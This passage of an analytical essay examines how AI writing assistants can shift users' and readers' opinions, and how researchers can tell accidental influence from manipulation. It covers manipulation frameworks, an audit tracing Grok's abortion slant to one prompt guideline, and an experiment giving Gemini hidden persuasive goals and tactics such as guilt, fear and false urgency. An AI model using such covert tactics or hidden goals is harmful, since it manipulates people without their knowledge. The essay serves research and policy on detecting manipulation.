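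Writers can also read a model's text without comparing it with alternatives. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that scientists who only proofread such text may reflect less and miss sloppy arguments. *Who Owns the Text?* recommends limiting suggestions to about a sentence, because with long ones the user approves text instead of writing it. Shorter suggestions should make each decision better informed, but a series of reasonable decisions can still produce a one-sided essay.

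A writer can't weigh an influence they don't notice. A human editor can question a "might" in the margin, and a writer who works with the same editor long enough learns to allow for that editor's tastes. But few people know which way their assistant leans, and most participants in the belief experiments missed even a strong, deliberate slant. On Christman's account, the writer may have lost no autonomy, since they might have been content with the influence had they noticed it, but they had no opportunity to object.

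Writers may feel in control without being autonomous. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* describes "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence while becoming dependent on an AI system. That would violate Christman's third condition.

A single edit usually reduces a writer's autonomy only slightly, because a writer who rereads the post the next day can put back a "might" that the assistant removed. A change of opinion that the writer never noticed is more serious, because they have no reason to check for it.

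### My text and everyone's views

All of this concerns an individual writer's complaint that their text no longer says what they think. *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (Srivastava, 2025) describes the models as sometimes "decoupling words from genuine human thought". A writer who knows what an assistant does to their text and uses it anyway has waived this complaint. But the complaint can also disappear because the assistant has changed the writer's opinion to match the text.

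Some philosophers believe that people have reasons to do their own writing even if they would happily hand it over. Castro and co-authors argue that writing a humanities paper helps cultivate a student's humanity, so using a chatbot can breach a duty to oneself. They add that this depends on teachers setting worthwhile assignments. The argument would be hard to extend to an email asking for leave.

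John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a broader reason. In a passage that Hedoin quotes, Mill complains that most educated people, even those who can "argue fluently for their opinions", have never put themselves in the position of someone who disagrees, and so don't really know the doctrine they profess. An assistant that supplies fluent arguments on request makes it easier to defend a view without considering the other side, although a writer can just as easily ask it for the best objection. Cordasco, who does use AI to find objections, suspects that his ability to defend a complex position in live conversation has declined somewhat.

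The collective complaint is that one assistant edits the posts of millions of people, which matters to everyone who relies on those people to think separately. The scale doesn't make any single edit worse. Mill thought that people could approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing from "persons of every variety of opinion". He was mainly arguing against censorship and social pressure, but his reasoning also applies to an assistant that forbids nothing, because readers can't learn from a view that nobody wrote down, whatever the reason.

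The value of independent views is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 1,000 residents each estimate how much AI tutors would improve results at the local school, and the council takes the average. Individual errors partly cancel out, but only to the extent that people don't all make the same ones. Let N be the number of residents and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors. If everyone is equally accurate on their own, the average is as reliable as one from this many fully independent people:

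N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 1,000 residents are uncorrelated, their judgments are equivalent to 1,000 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01 they are equivalent to about 91, and with 0.1 to about 10. Each resident may be as accurate as before, so none of them has grounds for an individual complaint. The correlation is above zero even without AI, because people already share schools and newspapers. Nobody appears to have measured how much writing assistants add to it.

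*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports a similar pattern in questions unrelated to politics. It defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, leading models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked for a text about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

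A student who gets Euclid's proof from a model has a correct answer, and something is lost only when a great many students get the same proof. Kirsten and colleagues don't think models should always maximise variety, because a standard answer is often the most useful.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that frequent use of models with default ideological leanings could also gradually make people's beliefs on contested questions more alike. This could stifle dissent and suppress minority views, though it might seem welcome in a polarised society. The evidence on ordinary assistants doesn't yet show such a shift in beliefs, so for now there is better support for the concern that they make people's wording and ideas more alike.

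The collective complaint holds even if every writer consents, because writers can't consent on behalf of the readers and voters who lose something. But it is hard to say the writers have wronged anyone. Nobody owes the public an original opinion, and people have always been free to repeat what they read in the newspaper. The complaint is better directed at developers and operators, who decide how one system treats everybody. Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024) argues that social influence is increasingly a design choice, and that technology does harm more often because people neglect a design's implications than because they have bad intentions.

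Assistants may also add to public debate by helping people who would otherwise have stayed silent. Including these people is fairer, since they have a stake in the decision, but it does less to improve the accuracy of the council's average. However many residents take part, the formula's result never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 when the correlation is 0.1.

The individual and collective complaints can also call for different remedies. An operator could preserve variety by offering each user a different idea at random, but a writer who drifts towards a random view has as much to complain about as one who drifts towards the common view. An assistant that stayed close to each writer's meaning would help with both complaints, unless the writers' opinions had already converged.

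## Tests for telling unintended influence from manipulation

An ordinary assistant and a slanted one can return the same version of the schools post, so investigators also need to find out how the developer trained the assistant, what the operator told it to do, and what happens when either of those changes.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on four properties, which they call axes:

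- Incentive: changing what people do, believe or want earns the system more reward in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it had reasoned or planned its way to an objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off.

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" (Carroll et al., 2023) describes manipulation along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) rather than choosing one definition. It reviews how researchers could measure each axis and the problems they would face. Incentive and intent matter most for separating accidental influence from manipulation, because accidental influence can be just as hidden and harmful as deliberate influence.

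### What the training rewards

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram. Its nodes represent the choices the system makes (decision nodes), what its training maximises (utility nodes), and everything else that matters (structure nodes). An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second. The system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from a decision node, through that thing, to a utility node.

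Suppose a developer gives the assistant one point whenever a writer accepts an edit. The decision is which edit to return, and the diagram has two branches:

- edit → how much the writer likes it → acceptance → reward
- acceptance → published post → readers' opinions and the writer's later opinion

The assistant has an incentive to make the writer like the edit, but not to change anyone's opinion about AI in schools, because those opinions don't affect its reward.

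Small changes to the product add such an arrow. If the operator also rewards the assistant for likes, readers' opinions affect the reward, and the assistant could get more of it by persuading readers (or by telling them what they already think). If the developer rewards total acceptances over a year, the writer's later opinions also affect the reward, since people accept more suggestions when they agree with them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems, which can't get anyone addicted in one step but might over many.

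The answer also depends on how you draw the diagram. In the version above, the writer's opinion changes only after publication. But a writer might accept the suggestion "Let's embrace the potential of AI" because they read it and find it convincing. Their opinion would then lie on the path to the reward, and the assistant would have an incentive to change it. Researchers would have to find out whether persuading writers makes them more likely to accept, since the diagram alone can't settle this. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the right nodes and arrows are often unclear, and that a model may not separate a person's beliefs from their preferences as neatly as a diagram does.

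An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove manipulation, because training may never have taught the system to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a model can copy manipulative phrasing from its training texts even if training never rewarded the phrasing's effect on people. Still, developers can change incentives. For example, a developer could count an accepted edit as a success only if independent raters judge that it kept the writer's position.

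### Whether the system intends anything

By a system's intent, Carroll and colleagues mean a pattern in its behaviour. They make no claim that it has a mind, and they don't excuse its designers. They summarise a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which a system roughly intends an action if:

1. it performed the action
2. it could have done something else
3. the action had at least as high an expected utility as any alternative, according to the system's own model of the world and its own utility function.

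Suppose writers accept 60% of careful edits and 70% of enthusiastic ones, and the assistant estimates both rates correctly. If it returns the enthusiastic edit, it intended that edit, because the edit was worth 0.7 points and the careful one 0.6.

This leaves open which of the edit's results the assistant intended. Carroll and colleagues also describe Ashton's definition of intended results, which is inspired by criminal law. It requires that the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Acceptance of the edit could meet all four conditions. A rise in readers' hopes for AI in schools fails at least two, because the assistant never observes what readers think and doesn't benefit if they change their minds.

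Applying either definition requires knowing what the system expects and values. A language model's expectations are implicit in its weights, so researchers can't look them up directly. Carroll and colleagues see some promise in interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal what a model's internal activity represents. The definitions are also harder to apply after training, when an assistant may no longer receive any points and "benefit" has to mean whatever would have earned points earlier.

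Another test avoids some of these problems by looking at behaviour. According to Carroll and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues roughly define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if that behaviour had different effects. If a salesman's flattery stops working and he switches to discounts, he was after the sale. Likewise, if researchers block a system's influence on people and the system finds another way to restore it, the system was probably pursuing that influence.

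To test whether an assistant's enthusiasm is aimed at changing readers' minds, a developer could retrain it with simulated readers whose opinions no longer respond to enthusiasm, while writers like enthusiastic edits as much as before. If the assistant keeps editing the same way, the enthusiasm probably wasn't aimed at readers. If it starts adding invented statistics that sway readers again, the enthusiasm probably was. The developer could then make writers indifferent to enthusiasm too. If the assistant then dropped the enthusiasm, it had presumably been using it to get edits accepted. Pepp and colleagues' account depends on why the wording is there, and these tests come close to establishing that.

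No such experiment on a writing assistant appears to have been published. A lack of adaptation after release would show very little, because an assistant with fixed weights can't respond to a change it can't detect. Retraining gives it a chance to respond, but this requires access to the training process, and simulated readers may not behave like real ones.

### Measuring covertness and harm

The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask people whether they noticed the influence. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how the system works, and that the question itself may prompt them to say yes. A comparison group would help researchers account for this prompting. If 30% of people with a slanted assistant call it biased, but so do 20% of those with a balanced one, only the ten-point difference suggests that anyone detected the slant. Researchers could also ask writers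 to predict how the assistant will change a post, which tests their understanding more directly.

A high score wouldn't show that anyone meant to hide something. Most participants in the belief experiments missed a deliberate slant, and the operator of an ordinary assistant may be unaware of its slant too. The definition also doesn't quite fit accidental influence, because it concerns awareness of what a system is *attempting*, and accidental influence may involve no attempt.

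Carroll and colleagues quote a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, in which an action harms someone if they "would have been on balance better off" without it. Working out what would have happened otherwise is hard. Comparing people with their earlier selves is a poor method, because opinions change for many reasons, including good ones such as reading the news. A control group that writes without the assistant gives a better baseline for the schools post, though someone still has to decide whether a more hopeful view of AI in schools leaves a person worse off.

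Intent is also a poor guide to harm. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to opt out. This is deliberate, and some would call it beneficial manipulation, but an ordinary writing assistant could do more harm by accident.

### Tracing Grok's slant to one guideline

X publishes the prompt behind its "Explain this post" feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature and examine its parts. They collected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, at most one per account, and had Grok explain each post five times. Each explanation consisted of three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral, guided by 15 labelled examples.

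For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated explanations of the same posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (margin of error 9 to 38), and 4 points more likely to oppose a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (1 to 8).

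This imbalance could have come from Grok's training, from its web searches or from the posts themselves. To find the cause, they repeated the test with each of X's four guidelines removed in turn. In short, the guidelines tell Grok to:

1. include only relevant context that is surprising, informative or entertaining
2. avoid stating the obvious
3. give "truthful and based insights", challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but stay objective
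4. use scientific studies and data, and be critical of sources.

Including the third guideline widened the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28) and the gap in opposition by 5 points (2 to 8). Without it, neither gap was statistically significant. No other guideline significantly widened both gaps. The first guideline made claims more neutral and the fourth made them less neutral, but neither effect was as lopsided.

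This is strong evidence that the guideline contributed to the imbalance, because the posts and the model stayed the same while the guideline changed. If GPT-5.4 labeled claims as pro-life too readily, that might exaggerate the original imbalance, but it wouldn't easily explain why the imbalance shrank when one line was missing. The result is still narrow, since the posts date from 2016 and cover one topic. The guideline also had its effect in combination with Grok and the other three guidelines, and a different model might treat a different view of abortion as the mainstream narrative.

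The audit doesn't show why X wrote the guideline, which doesn't mention abortion and contains no instruction to take a side. X may have written it to help the pro-life cause, to please users who distrust the news media, or just to make the explanations less bland. Any of these motives would produce the same prompt and the same 1,170 claims. On a topic where Grok treats the conservative view as mainstream, the same guideline might push its explanations toward the liberal view.

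To learn X's purpose, you would have to apply something like the adaptation test to the company and ask whether it would have kept the guideline if the guideline had favoured pro-choice posts. Internal messages and test results could help answer that. X's response to the audit is weaker evidence, since a company might leave the guideline alone because it likes the slant or because it has other priorities.

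A neutral-looking prompt doesn't rule out manipulation. An operator could try twenty harmless-sounding guidelines, measure the slant each one produces and keep the one that best suits its interests. The prompt would look the same as one that somebody wrote without considering politics, so only records of the testing would show that the operator chose it for its slant.

### Models told to manipulate and models only told to persuade

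Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden purposes by assigning a model a purpose. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy or getting people to put more money into the riskier of two funds.

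One version had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The other had a similar goal but no instruction to use those tactics, and it was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's methods separately from its results. For methods, another language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics:

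- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the version given only a persuasive goal. So a model with a persuasive goal sometimes uses these tactics without being told to.

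Both versions had been told to favour one side, so the 8.8% doesn't estimate how often ordinary assistants manipulate people. Studying unintended influence would require another version that discusses the same topics without a goal. Comparing it with the version that was given only a goal would show how much influence the goal adds.

The results also don't support judging influence by counting tactics. In the policy conversations, one version used the tactics more than three times as often as the other, but there was no significant difference in how often the two changed beliefs. Both did so more often than the cards. The instruction to manipulate made more difference elsewhere, leading more people to strengthen an existing belief about the investment and more to switch their preferred supplement.

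A list of tactics like this one would probably miss the changes to the schools post. Deleting "might" doesn't involve guilt, fear or a false promise. The closest match is "Let's", if you count it as pressure to conform.

### A sequence of checks

None of these methods is enough alone, but they work reasonably well in order, since there is no point in asking why an assistant has an influence before establishing that it does:

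1. Measure the influence. Compare edits of many posts from both sides with the originals, and compare the opinions of people randomly assigned to write with or without the assistant.
2. Find the cause by changing the operator's instructions, the model and the user's request one at a time.
3. Follow the reward. Check whether changing opinions would help the assistant score better in training or help the operator make money.
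4. Block the influence, leave the reward in place, and see whether the assistant finds another way to exert it.
5. Look at what the developer and operator tested, knew and decided.
6. Find out whether the influence gives people reasons they can weigh, and whether it leaves them worse off.

The ordinary assistant's one enthusiastic edit of the schools post isn't enough even for the first check, and AI in schools wasn't among the 13 topics on which Tsirtsis and colleagues measured editing bias. Suppose a larger test found a bias in favour of AI in schools, and the bias persisted across several rewordings of the operator's instruction. The cause would then probably lie in the model. The case for unintended influence would be about as strong as possible if, in addition, opinions about AI in schools didn't affect the reward, the assistant didn't adapt when researchers blocked its influence, and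 company records showed that nobody had considered the topic.

The bias in the teaching-software seller's assistant should disappear if researchers remove the instruction to present AI in education favourably. Changing readers' opinions could also increase the seller's sales, and the instruction shows what the operator wanted. The adaptation test hardly matters here, because the operator can have an aim even if the model has none.

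The checks are inconclusive if the enthusiasm has mixed causes. Writers may accept an enthusiastic edit partly because it is clearer and partly because it persuades them. Changing their opinions then contributes to the reward, perhaps very little, and there is no agreed threshold for how much it must contribute before the influence counts as an aim.

The tests also can't classify an operator who discovers the bias in March and hasn't changed the button by November. Records can establish that the operator knew, but whether knowing and doing nothing amounts to manipulation depends on the definition. On Tarsney's account, most of them are irrelevant to that question, because only the outcome for the people influenced matters.

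The biggest practical obstacle is outsiders' limited access to evidence. They can measure an assistant's edits, but they can test the operator's instructions only if they know them, as they did with Grok. They seldom see the training set-up or internal records. An outside audit will therefore often establish a slant, and sometimes its cause, without establishing whether anyone intended it.

### What EU law requires

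Two provisions of the EU's AI Act could apply to writing assistants, and they treat intent differently.

Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative AI practices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
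3. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Negotiators added the words "or the effect" to the original proposal for the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, this change extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

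The Commission says the system itself can deploy a manipulative technique "without any human intending" it to, even though "purposefully" seems to require intent. A model might learn such a technique from its training texts, or because human raters scored it highly. But behaviour that is "merely incidental" doesn't count, provided the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines don't explain how to tell a learned technique from an incidental one, so a regulator would need something like the incentive and adaptation tests. It would probably be easier to establish whether the company took precautions.

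The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot designed to promote healthy habits. If it pushes vulnerable users into excessive exercise and serious injury is reasonably foreseeable, the ban can apply even though the maker never intended this. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the ban means, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

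The schools post falls far short of that example. The Commission requires more than a minor influence and is mainly concerned with physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. It also wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A somewhat more favorable view of AI in schools almost certainly isn't significant harm. The seller's assistant might escape the ban for the same reason, even though its objective is obvious.

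The Act's election rule classes AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum". The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) explain that companies may sell high-risk systems in the EU only after a risk assessment. Because the rule depends on intended use, an ordinary assistant whose edits happened to favour one candidate would fall outside this category, however many votes it changed.

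An operator that hides its aim might fall outside it too. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An operator that wanted to swing a referendum, but described its button only as a way to improve posts, could argue that influencing votes wasn't the intended use. That argument wouldn't avoid the ban on manipulation, which covers hidden objectives as well as effects.

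Tsirtsis and colleagues see a "severe accountability gap" in EU law. They are right that the AI Act's election category wouldn't cover the features they studied. They add that the Act might apply if research showed that such features affect voting, but the category depends on what the features are intended for, which that evidence wouldn't change. The evidence would matter more under the Act's ban on manipulation, which they don't discuss in their legal analysis.

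They also wrongly describe the AI Act as "not yet in force". It entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, *Prohibited practices*). The election category doesn't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). Rules that already apply may also have little practical effect. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

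There is still a gap, but it concerns harm more than intent. The ban can cover unintended influence, but not influence that shifts millions of opinions slightly without seriously hurting anyone. The University of Oxford is more cautious than the paper, saying that current frameworks "do not directly address" this kind of influence.

The EU's Digital Services Act may be a better fit for assistants on social media because it addresses effects on the public as a whole. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to investigate and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased edits as such a risk without evidence that the edits affect public debate. A platform could collect that evidence by switching off its "improve" button for a random share of users, ideally whole communities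 at a time, and comparing those users' writing and beliefs with everyone else's.
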